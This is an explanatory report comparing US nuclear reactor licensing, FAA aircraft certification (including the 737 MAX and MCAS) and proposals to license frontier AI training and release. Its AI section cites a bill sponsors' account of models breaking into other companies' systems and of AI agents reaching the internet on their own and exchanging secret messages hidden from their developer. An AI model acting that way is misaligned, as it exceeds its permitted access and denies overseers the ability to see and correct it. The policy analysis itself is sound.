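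To license a reactor, the NRC must find that it will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Act doesn't define the phrase. The NRC presumes that a plant meeting all its regulations is adequately safe, but can demand more if it finds a danger the regulations don't cover. The applicant has the burden of proof, as in drug licensing.

Adequate protection allows some risk, but the NRC has never set a numerical limit. The closest it has come is a set of safety goals from 1986. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, the goal allows an added risk of one in 2 million a year. A plant can miss this goal and still operate legally.

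In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the NRC can't consider cost when it decides what counts as adequate protection under the Act, so a company that can't afford that protection can't get a licence. But another section of the Act lets the NRC require more than adequate protection, and the court held that the agency may weigh costs when it does so.

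The distinction matters most for plants that already have a licence. An owner who has spent billions on a reactor that met every rule has reason to object if the rules then change. Under the backfit rule, the NRC can impose a new requirement on such a plant only if the requirement would substantially increase safety and the benefit justifies the cost. The agency doesn't have to meet this test if it needs the change to ensure adequate protection or to make the plant comply with existing rules.

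As a simplified example of the NRC's cost-benefit test, suppose a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would expose the surrounding population to a total of 2 million person-rem (the sum of everyone's individual radiation doses). A new valve that halved the chance would prevent an average of 10 person-rem a year (0.000005 × 2,000,000), or 300 over the plant's remaining 30 years. The NRC values each person-rem at about $5,200, so the benefit is $1.56 million, ignoring property damage and the discounting of future benefits. The valve would pass the test if it cost $1 million but not if it cost $5 million. If the NRC decided that adequate protection required the valve, the plant would have to install it even at $50 million.

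Much therefore depends on whether the NRC judges a safety measure necessary for adequate protection. In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare portable pumps and generators for a long loss of power. It classed these as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that they were worth the money. The staff also wanted some plants to fit filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent steam in an accident. The staff estimated that the filters would cost more than the benefits it had quantified, but argued that other benefits justified them. The commissioners dropped the idea in 2015.

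### Once the plant is running

The NRC posts inspectors permanently at operating plants and can fine their owners. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency took 73 of its more serious enforcement actions in 2024 and 71 in 2025. It can also order an owner to change a plant or shut it down, and suspend or revoke the licence. Such an order can take effect immediately if safety requires it, and the owner can then contest it at a hearing, where the NRC's staff must defend it. In March 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping in the control room.

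The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how hard it can be to use this power. In late 2001 the NRC's staff suspected cracks at the top of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31. The owner objected, and the agency let the plant run until February 16, 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a liner about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money, even though the law excludes cost from judgements of adequate protection.

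Owners can renew a licence for 20 years at a time. The review focuses on ageing equipment and environmental effects, and the plant doesn't have to meet the standards for a new plant. Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina received a second renewal in March 2025, which lets its reactors run for up to 80 years. A timely application keeps the old licence in force while the NRC considers the renewal, so one reactor at Diablo Canyon in California kept running after its licence's original end date in November 2024.

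### What falls outside the licence

The NRC can regulate only certain radioactive materials and the facilities that make or use them. It can't refuse a licence because a wind farm would be cheaper, and it can't regulate a dangerous machine that involves none of these materials. A fusion reactor would generate nuclear power without using uranium or plutonium, so the NRC decided in 2023 to regulate fusion under its rules for radioactive materials, which are much less strict than its rules for fission reactors. Congress endorsed that approach the next year.

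The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence for equipment that can use nuclear fuel in amounts that matter to national security, or in a way that affects public health and safety. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote a rule that applied this requirement to practically every ordinary reactor, whatever its size. Texas, Utah and the reactor company Last Energy sued to overturn the rule on December 30, 2024, and other states and companies later joined them.

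Last Energy's design would produce 20 megawatts of electricity. According to the *Texas v. NRC First Amended Complaint* (2025), the reactor sits inside a sealed container with twelve-inch steel walls and has "no credible mode of radioactive release even in the worst reasonable scenario". Haynes Boone's *Let My Nuclear Reactors Go* identifies the core of the case as the lack of a *de minimis* standard, meaning a level of risk too small for the NRC to regulate.

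The plaintiffs have a fair point about the text, since a rule covering every reactor makes the Act's qualifying words almost useless. But reviews exist to check claims like the one that a reactor is too safe to need a review, and if the NRC didn't check it, the states might have to. *NRC lawsuit could hand states power over advanced reactors* (Camacho, 2025) found that many in the industry feared this result. A company that hopes to sell one design nationwide would understandably prefer a single regulator. *Lawsuit challenging NRC's SMR licensing paused until September* (ExchangeMonitor, 2025) reported that the judge had paused the case until September 29 for settlement talks.

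Research reactors need a licence, but Congress limited how strictly the NRC can regulate them. Section 104(c) of the Act allows only the minimum regulation that will protect the public and national security and "permit the conduct of widespread and diverse research and development". Universities run most of these reactors, and even the largest have less than 1% of the heat output of a big power plant. The NRC still has a veto over them. After a fuel element partly melted in a research reactor at a federal laboratory in Maryland in February 2021, the laboratory couldn't restart the reactor until the NRC agreed in March 2023. Commercial developers can use Section 104(c) too, as Kairos did to license its Hermes test reactor.

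The Energy Department and the armed forces approve their own reactors. The Navy runs dozens in submarines and aircraft carriers without an NRC licence. In 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to let private companies build test reactors under its authority, and the department chose Last Energy as one of the first participants. A company that wants to sell the design as an ordinary power plant must still apply to the NRC. The Energy Department also exists partly to promote nuclear power, so this route brings back some of the conflict that led Congress to break up the AEC. The December 2026 law addresses this in a small way by requiring the department to post its decisions on such reactors online within 24 hours. The requirement comes from a transparency bill that the law absorbed, which the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six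 Bills* describes.

States can block a nuclear plant on economic grounds. In 1976 California banned new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to permanently dispose of their waste. Pacific Gas & Electric argued that only the federal government could impose such a ban, but in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for California. The Court held that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but that states keep their traditional power to decide whether they need a power plant and can afford it. It accepted California's explanation that unsolved waste problems could make nuclear power expensive. Either the NRC or a state can therefore veto a new reactor, and a state that fears an accident has an incentive to give economic reasons for its veto.

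### What has changed since 2024

The Accelerating Deployment of Versatile, Advanced Nuclear for Clean Energy (ADVANCE) Act, which became law on July 9, 2024, called for more efficient licensing (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It cut the hourly fees that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews of their reactors. It also required the NRC to add to its mission statement the aim of not limiting nuclear energy unnecessarily. The NRC now has 25 months to decide on a combined licence for a reactor that uses an already licensed design and would be built next to an existing plant.

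Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on May 23, 2025, went further, directing the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and any renewal within 12. It also directed the agency to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* sets out the timetable for rewriting the agency's rules, with proposed rules due within nine months of the order and final rules within 18, by November 23, 2026.

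Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the NRC was confident of meeting that date. But by September, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) showed that the most important rules would be late. The NRC expected to finish a special licensing route for very small reactors, which may address some of Last Energy's complaints, in January 2027, and the main rule on reactor licensing in February. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) called the main rule, a 553-page proposal, perhaps the most consequential in a generation. Part of the delay comes from the White House, which since 2025 has reviewed the NRC's significant rules before publication. These reviews took 70 days on average (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026).

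The NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order in October 2026. It lets applicants rely on tests and approvals from the Energy Department or the military. The order had said that the NRC should consider only risks from the new commercial use and not reopen those the other department had already addressed. Under the final rule, however, applicants must still prove that they meet the NRC's requirements and must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).

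In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts that Congress created to examine reactor applications. The committee will concentrate on important safety questions, including those about "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This makes sense for repeated copies of a reactor, provided that someone notices any differences between a copy and the original.

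None of these measures changes the legal standard of adequate protection. They mostly reduce the time and staff available to apply it, and it is too early to know whether the reviews will be worse or just quicker. The deadlines may not last, since another president could revoke the order. *Strengthening American Nuclear Energy Act of 2026*, by the nuclear investment firm Nucleation Capital, describes a bill that would write the deadlines into law. Under the order, the NRC loses some of its fees if a review takes longer than 18 months, but the company still can't start building without a licence.

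## How aircraft certification works and where the FAA's power stops

An airliner needs three FAA certificates before it can carry passengers, and the airline that flies it needs a fourth. The FAA approves the design, then the factory, then each aircraft the factory makes. Once the FDA has approved a drug, by contrast, the factory can make millions of pills without separate approval for each one.

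Aircraft certification began in 1926, decades before the FAA existed. Congress created the agency in 1958 after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, to which Mark and Scher trace its origin. Manufacturers and airlines had asked for certification because they doubted that many people would fly without it. This supports Carpenter's argument that a gatekeeper can help create a market, at least where customers fear for their own lives.

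### Four certificates

Chapter 447 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code sets a separate test for each certificate. If the FAA finds that an applicant passes, it must issue the certificate.

| Certificate | Holder | What the FAA must find |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Manufacturer | The design is sound, performs properly and meets the FAA's standards |
| Production | Manufacturer | Copies will match the approved design |
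| Airworthiness | Owner of the aircraft | This aircraft matches the design and is in condition for safe operation |
| Air carrier operating | Airline | The airline has the right equipment and can operate safely |

A company can design an airliner and build a prototype without government approval. To fly the prototype, it needs an experimental certificate, which allows test flights but no paying passengers. It also applies for a type certificate and agrees with the FAA on which rules the design must meet. Many of these rules are concrete. For example, the wing must bear 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and a full cabin of passengers must be able to get out within 90 seconds with half the exits blocked. The company shows by test, calculation or inspection that the design meets each rule. Concrete rules leave less to judgement than the "adequate protection" standard for reactors,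 probably because regulators have had a century of aviation accidents to learn from.

A new airliner can't enter service until the FAA is satisfied, and the law sets no deadline for the decision. The Boeing 737-10, the largest version of the 737 MAX, first flew in June 2021. The FAA certified it in 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Boeing (2026). The first customer, WestJet, also had to wait for Canada's own approval. *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026) reported on December 3 that the Canadian regulator expected to approve the plane within weeks.

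According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer that holds a production certificate can obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing". It doesn't have to provide new proof each time, though the FAA may inspect the aircraft first.

An airline's operating certificate covers areas such as pilot training and maintenance. Under the U.S. Code's *Air carrier operating certificates*, it must also specify the places the airline may serve and the airways it may use. Even a well-built aircraft therefore can't carry passengers for an airline that the FAA considers unfit to fly it.

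### Novel designs and very rare failures

Detailed rules work badly when a design includes a feature that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. The FAA then writes "special conditions", extra rules meant to make that design as safe as the ordinary rules would make a conventional one. It usually invites public comment on them, but it doesn't need a new law or a rewrite of its general standards. The manufacturer can't treat a gap in the rules as permission.

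In 2007 the FAA wrote special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787, because its existing rules were written when aircraft batteries used older chemistries. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, batteries on two aircraft failed within ten days, and the FAA grounded the 787 for about three months. The special conditions had covered this danger, but Boeing's estimate of its likelihood was far too low.

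The FAA has to rely on such estimates because it expects a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The figure comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures of the aircraft's systems. If an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, each must occur no more than once per billion hours to keep the total at that rate.

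No company can demonstrate a failure rate this low by flying. By the approximation used earlier for the heater, it would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure to show it with 95% confidence. The 737-10's test flights would have supplied about 3,000 hours if they had averaged three hours each.

Engineers calculate a system's risk from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 hours. If the system acts only when two independent sensors agree, the chance that both are wrong in the same hour is 1 in 100,000 × 100,000, or 1 in 10 billion, which easily meets the standard for catastrophic failures. If the system relies on one sensor, the chance is 1 in 100,000. That is far too high for a catastrophic failure but about acceptable for a "major" one, which would give the crew more work that they could still handle. Whether one sensor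 is enough can therefore depend on how engineers classify the failure and who checks the classification.

### Company employees who act for the FAA

The person who does the checking often works for the manufacturer. The U.S. Code lets the FAA delegate tests, inspections and the issuing of certificates to qualified private persons. The agency can reverse their decisions and can withdraw the delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate.

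At a large manufacturer, the FAA authorises a unit of the company to decide, on the government's behalf, whether the company has met the rules. When the FAA was reviewing the 737 MAX, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 engineers and inspectors on Boeing's payroll, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw them.

There are practical reasons to let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work. An airliner has millions of parts, the people who understand them best tend to work for the manufacturer, and many findings are routine. If the FAA made every finding itself, it would need thousands more specialists or much longer reviews. But an employee who reports a problem may delay a project worth billions to the employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had felt potential undue pressure.

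### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It applied to amend the type certificate that the FAA had first issued for the 737 in 1967, so some parts of the design had to meet only older rules. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training.

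The MAX's larger engines sat further forward and could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. At first MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and could activate more than once. MCAS took its readings from a single sensor on the side of the nose.

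By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, including the work on MCAS. Boeing's engineers had classed a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because they assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

The FAA group that decided on pilot training didn't know that MCAS now worked at low speeds. Boeing's chief technical pilot had asked the group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the next year. Other FAA staff had seen the low-speed version during test flights, so part of the problem was that the agency's offices didn't share what they knew with each other.

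On October 29, 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots couldn't keep the nose up, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots of an existing emergency procedure. In December, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

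China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the European Union did so on March 12. The FAA followed on March 13. It lifted its order 616 days later, on November 18, 2020, after Boeing had changed the MCAS flight-control software to compare readings from two sensors and the FAA had required simulator training for pilots.

The FAA itself decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash, although it had the power to ground the aircraft and an estimate that more people would die. It judged the risk tolerable for the few months that a fix should take. The case is usually described as a failure of delegation, and the wrong classification did go through Boeing. More FAA engineers on the original review might have caught the reliance on a single sensor, but they wouldn't necessarily have made the agency quicker to ground its country's best-selling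 airliner.

### What Congress changed in 2020

A law enacted in December 2020 dealt mainly with what manufacturers must tell the FAA. Under the U.S. Code as amended, a manufacturer must disclose any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilots, including how the system can fail. It must also report later changes that would materially alter what it submitted. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the price of an airliner. The FAA must also revoke the airline pilot's licence of anyone who holds one and knowingly makes a false statement on these matters for a manufacturer.

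To keep information from being scattered, Congress also ordered the FAA to make any company that wants to amend a type certificate list all the system changes it knows of at the time in a single document, according to notes to the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*. For each new airliner, the FAA must also assemble a team that includes experts in software, flight controls and human factors (the study of how people behave when using machines).

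The FAA can still delegate findings, but its power to do so is narrower than before. If a feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about how people will react before it delegates. This check covers the kind of mistake Boeing made with MCAS, although the FAA can skip it for work it considers routine.

Congress soon had to relax another part of the law, which barred the FAA from certifying an airliner from December 2022 unless it had a modern system for alerting its crew. The smallest and largest versions of the MAX lacked one. Adding it would have made their cockpits different from those of the MAXs already flying, which might have confused pilots. Congress waived the requirement in December 2022, on condition that Boeing improve the sensor system and the stall warnings.

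### Suspending a certificate

The FAA can act in several ways once an aircraft is in service, most often by issuing an airworthiness directive, which orders all owners of a given type to inspect or repair it, sometimes before the next flight. The FDA had no comparable intermediate option with Vioxx.

The FAA can amend, suspend or revoke a certificate if a reinspection or other investigation shows that safety requires it. The holder normally gets a chance to answer the charges first, and can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that also investigates accidents. Under the U.S. Code, an appeal suspends the FAA's order until the board decides, and the board doesn't have to accept the FAA's version of the facts. The holder can challenge the board's ruling in court, but the FAA can do so only if it thinks the ruling would seriously hamper its work.

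In an emergency, the order takes effect immediately. The holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer that request within five days and decide the appeal itself within 60. According to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the holder must surrender the certificate in the meantime.

The five-day review offers less protection than it seems to. Under the board's rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, the judge must assume that the FAA's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would amount to an emergency. A certificate holder who disputes the facts has to wait for the full appeal. Congress created the review in 2000, after a long dispute over the FAA's grounding of the airshow pilot Bob Hoover. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* found that none of the first 24 people to apply had obtained a stay. The sample is small and old,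 and some of the 24 may well have been dangerous pilots.

The FAA rarely uses this power against an entire design. It did so on June 6, 1979, suspending the type certificate of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10 after an engine tore off one in Chicago and 273 people died. It restored the certificate 37 days later, after tracing the damage largely to poor maintenance. In 2019 it left the MAX's type certificate in place but ordered operators not to fly the aircraft.

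A company has less recourse while it is still applying. If it disagrees with an FAA finding on whether a design meets the rules, it can appeal within the agency as far as the Administrator, but the 2020 law bars courts from reviewing the result. An established airline facing suspension therefore gets an outside judge sooner than a manufacturer waiting for approval.

### The cap on 737 production

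On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in mid-air. Boeing's workers had removed this "door plug" during a repair and hadn't refitted its four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft for about three weeks. It then limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 a month, a step it had never taken before. The law allows this because a production certificate can include any terms that safety requires.

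The limit was a partial veto. The MAX's design was still approved and Boeing could still sell it, but the company couldn't increase production until it had shown that its factory was under control. If the FAA had halted production entirely, Boeing's suppliers might have laid off skilled workers, and airlines would have gone without new aircraft because of a defect that inspectors could check for in minutes.

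The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. In May 2026 it backed an increase to 47 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*), which was still the approved rate in early December. The rise from 38 to 47 allows 108 more aircraft a year. Boeing's next step is 52 a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*), which it is targeting for 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). An FAA audit must come before that increase. On November 23, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that the agency had added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, but the company couldn't deliver aircraft from the new line there until the audit was complete.

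The limit hasn't always constrained Boeing's output. The company built fewer than 38 aircraft a month for much of 2024, partly because of a strike. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the slow progress towards a steady 47 a month to wing production. It is therefore hard to say how many more aircraft Boeing would have built without the FAA's decision.

The FAA also returned some delegated work in stages. It had taken back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months, according to Shepardson, the FAA said it had found comparable quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it let Boeing issue them all. Few regulators compare a company's inspectors with their own so directly. The result is encouraging,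 although Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching and that their authority depended on the outcome.

### What can fly with less approval or none

The FAA requires less when fewer people are exposed to a risk they didn't choose. A home-built aircraft doesn't need a type certificate if amateurs did more than half the work for education or recreation. The FAA inspects the aircraft, issues an experimental certificate and usually restricts the first 25 to 40 hours of flight to a test area. The owner can take friends along but can't charge them.

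For light-sport aircraft, the manufacturer declares that its design meets industry standards the FAA has accepted, which is a form of self-certification. A rule that took full effect in July 2026 opened this category to larger and faster aircraft.

An ultralight needs no certificate, and neither does its pilot. To qualify, it must have a single seat, weigh less than 254 pounds empty, carry no more than five gallons of fuel and fly no faster than 55 knots. The FAA accepts that the pilot may die in a crash, but it bans flights over towns to protect other people.

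Public aircraft are also exempt. When a government agency uses its own aircraft for work such as firefighting or police patrols, the agency decides whether the aircraft is airworthy, though its pilots must still obey air traffic rules. The armed forces also approve their own aircraft, much as they approve their own reactors.

The FAA can't refuse an airline on the grounds that its routes already have enough flights. Another agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, once had that power and admitted no new major airlines between 1938 and 1978. Congress then deregulated fares and routes and closed the board at the end of 1984, but left safety certification unchanged.

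### Launch licences

The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, under a 1984 law that gives it a narrower veto. It considers danger to the public and property, national security and foreign policy, but it doesn't certify that the rocket works. A company can launch a rocket that will probably explode, as long as the debris is very unlikely to hurt anyone. The expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public must be no more than 1 in 10,000 per launch. With 200 launches a year, all at that limit, there would be an average of one casualty every 50 years.

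Congress gave the FAA 180 days to decide on a launch licence application after accepting it. Discussions before acceptance can take months and don't count towards that limit. If the FAA hasn't decided by day 120, it must tell the company what is outstanding. If it misses the deadline, it must notify Congress, but the company still can't launch without a licence.

The Trump administration is trying to shorten the process further. In October 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation proposed letting companies combine three safety analyses into one and giving them more ways to show an equivalent level of safety (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions*). A month later, it added proposals on when a rocket must abort its flight and promised a larger overhaul in 2027 (*Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*).

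The FAA's veto over commercial spaceflight is narrowest on the safety of the people on board. In 2004 Congress barred the agency from making general rules to protect them, so that the new industry could try different designs before regulators settled on one. Instead, the company must tell passengers in writing about the risks and that the government hasn't certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must then sign a consent form. The FAA can restrict a design feature or practice only after that feature or practice has killed or seriously injured someone on a flight, or come close to doing so.

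In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight over California after the co-pilot unlocked part of its tail too early. The co-pilot died. The NTSB found that FAA managers had filtered out their staff's questions to the builder when these didn't bear directly on public safety. The limit on the FAA's power had therefore restricted what its engineers could ask, though nobody can know whether one of those questions would have exposed the craft's vulnerability to the co-pilot's mistake.

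The ban on general passenger safety rules for commercial spaceflight was supposed to last eight years. Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024, and it now runs until January 1, 2028. By then the industry will have gone more than 23 years without such rules. Its best argument for waiting longer is that very few people have flown, so regulators have little evidence on which to base a rule.

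## The case for licensing both the training and the release of frontier AI

Supporters of a full licence think the developer of a frontier model should have to prove it safe before training it, and again before releasing it. They fear that a model could help a terrorist make a new virus, or act on its own in ways its developer can't stop. No fine or lawsuit could undo the resulting deaths, and a stop order is little use if the first sign of danger is the disaster itself. A model can also do harm before its release, if its developer is already using it or if someone steals it.

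*Certified Safe*, the 2024 proposal for approval regulation, emphasizes the risk of theft. A trained model is essentially a large file of weights, so a foreign government that copied it would have what the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make. If regulators first checked security when the developer applied to release the model, the file might already have spent months in a poorly guarded data centre.

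Penalties also deter less when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a release would earn a developer $2 billion but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $10 billion, five times the profit. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion and the release still looks worthwhile. Competition also encourages release, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

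Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the newest full-licence bill in September 2026 and pointed to recent events to justify it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to discover. All three companies had promised to stop or delay work on models they couldn't make safe, but the sponsors argued that none had backed those promises with meaningful action.

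Casar said that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This slightly overstates the contrast, since carmakers certify their own cars, but they do so to federal standards, which frontier AI does not have yet.

### From Senate testimony to a model bill

Licensing had early support from inside the industry. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the company favoured risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing requirement.

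*Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Markus Anderljung and colleagues in July 2023, based its case for regulation on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model after deployment, and models can spread quickly to people who couldn't have built them. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, with licensing as one option. In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that called for licences. President Biden's executive order the next month required developers only to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

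In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, turned the idea into a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It sorted AI systems into four tiers, from low to extremely high concern, and required permits for the upper ones. A fast-track process would have exempted tools such as self-driving cars and fraud detectors. Officials would also have had emergency powers to halt dangerous AI work at short notice, so the bill combined prior approval with stop orders, as the NRC's powers do.

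### "Certified Safe", gate by gate

*Certified Safe* gives the most detailed account of how such a licence might work. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration, with procedures based mostly on the FAA's type certificate. It divides a model's life into five phases, with an approval at the end of each.

In the first phase, the developer would discuss its plans informally with the agency and report how much compute it expects to use. A project below 10²⁶ FLOP would normally need no further permission, although the agency could require it for one with an unusual design. The agency would license only the model, and other rules would cover the products that other companies build on it.

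Above the threshold, the developer needs a training authorisation. Its application must cover five things:

- the model's design, training data and intended use
- a timetable for training, with the compute for each stage
- predictions of what the model will be able to do at various checkpoints, which are saved versions of a half-trained model
- safety measures during training, with a margin in case the model turns out more capable than expected
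- the security of every data centre that will hold the weights

A board of agency officials and independent experts would check the application, focusing most on the predictions, because they determine how much safety and security the developer must provide. Suppose the developer predicts that the half-trained model will complete 30% to 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and it completes 60%. The agency could then pause training until the developer has strengthened its safeguards to match. A developer that predicts 60% to be safe has to pay for protection it may not need. Errors in either direction cost money, so the developer has a reason to learn to forecast well.

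This incentive is clever, but it works best for models that resemble earlier ones. Developers can predict a model's average error from its compute fairly reliably, but particular skills may appear suddenly. *Certified Safe* concedes that its forecasting method may miss these skills, and it would allow wide margins of error for novel models. The training gate would therefore be least strict for the models regulators understand least.

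While the model trains, the agency and the developer agree on a list of requirements for release, called the "certification basis", and on experiments to test each one. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the agency verifies the results. If the model passes, the developer receives a document stating where and how it may deploy the model, and instructions for keeping it safe afterwards. Writing the list during training lets the agency fit it to the model. But by then the developer has spent much of its money, which creates the kind of momentum toward approval that Justice Douglas feared with half-built reactors.

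The last phase is monitoring after release, backed by the power to order a recall. *Certified Safe* argues that an agency able to force recalls would effectively control release anyway. But the FAA had that power over the 737 MAX and didn't use it after the first crash. A recall also can't retrieve model weights once they have been published.

The proposal also cites the FAA's safety record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the two 737 MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines, though the FAA had certified the aircraft. It also predates the January 2025 collision near Washington, which killed 67 people but wasn't a failure of certification. Flying is still extremely safe, but the FAA learned from accidents, and supporters of AI licensing don't want regulators to have to learn that way.

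*Certified Safe* acknowledges that a developer might secretly use a model inside the company or file false results. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of safety requirements, and that it is uncertain whether tests can support the agency's decision. It suggests that Congress could begin by requiring approval for release and add approval for training later.

### Notice first, approval later

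In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, published online in 2025), Belfield proposes introducing a training licence gradually. Companies would first notify the government of each frontier training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those nuclear operators prepare. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run, as they do rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Release would require a separate approval based on independent tests. If the results fell short, regulators could demand more tests, further training or stronger safeguards.

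US laws on drugs and new chemicals first required companies to notify the government, and later to get its approval. Gradual steps give a government time to build expertise before it has to make hard decisions. But Congress began requiring approval for drugs only after the thalidomide disaster, and a plan to tighten AI controls over time might likewise not be carried out until after a disaster.

Belfield would enforce licensing through the supply of advanced chips. A company that refused oversight couldn't assemble enough of them for a frontier training run. Auditors could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre, and a chip that was slow to answer might be busy with an unreported run. This approach works only if frontier training still needs enormous, visible concentrations of hardware. Belfield accepts that the case weakens if developers find much more efficient methods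 or spread training across many sites.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, proposes turning the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, into an independent regulator that would issue three types of licence. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres and cloud providers operating above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would need another, and would have to know who their customers were. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need a third, and would have to declare each application's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if an application closely resembled one already licensed and added no significant capability.

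The hardware threshold is much lower than it looks. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so about 100 of them would reach the threshold of 10¹⁷. At full capacity, they would take 10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to train one model at the training threshold. Someone could combine many small sites, which is a reason to monitor them, but the licence would also cover many operators that could never train a frontier model by themselves.

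### The 2026 bill for a Department of AI

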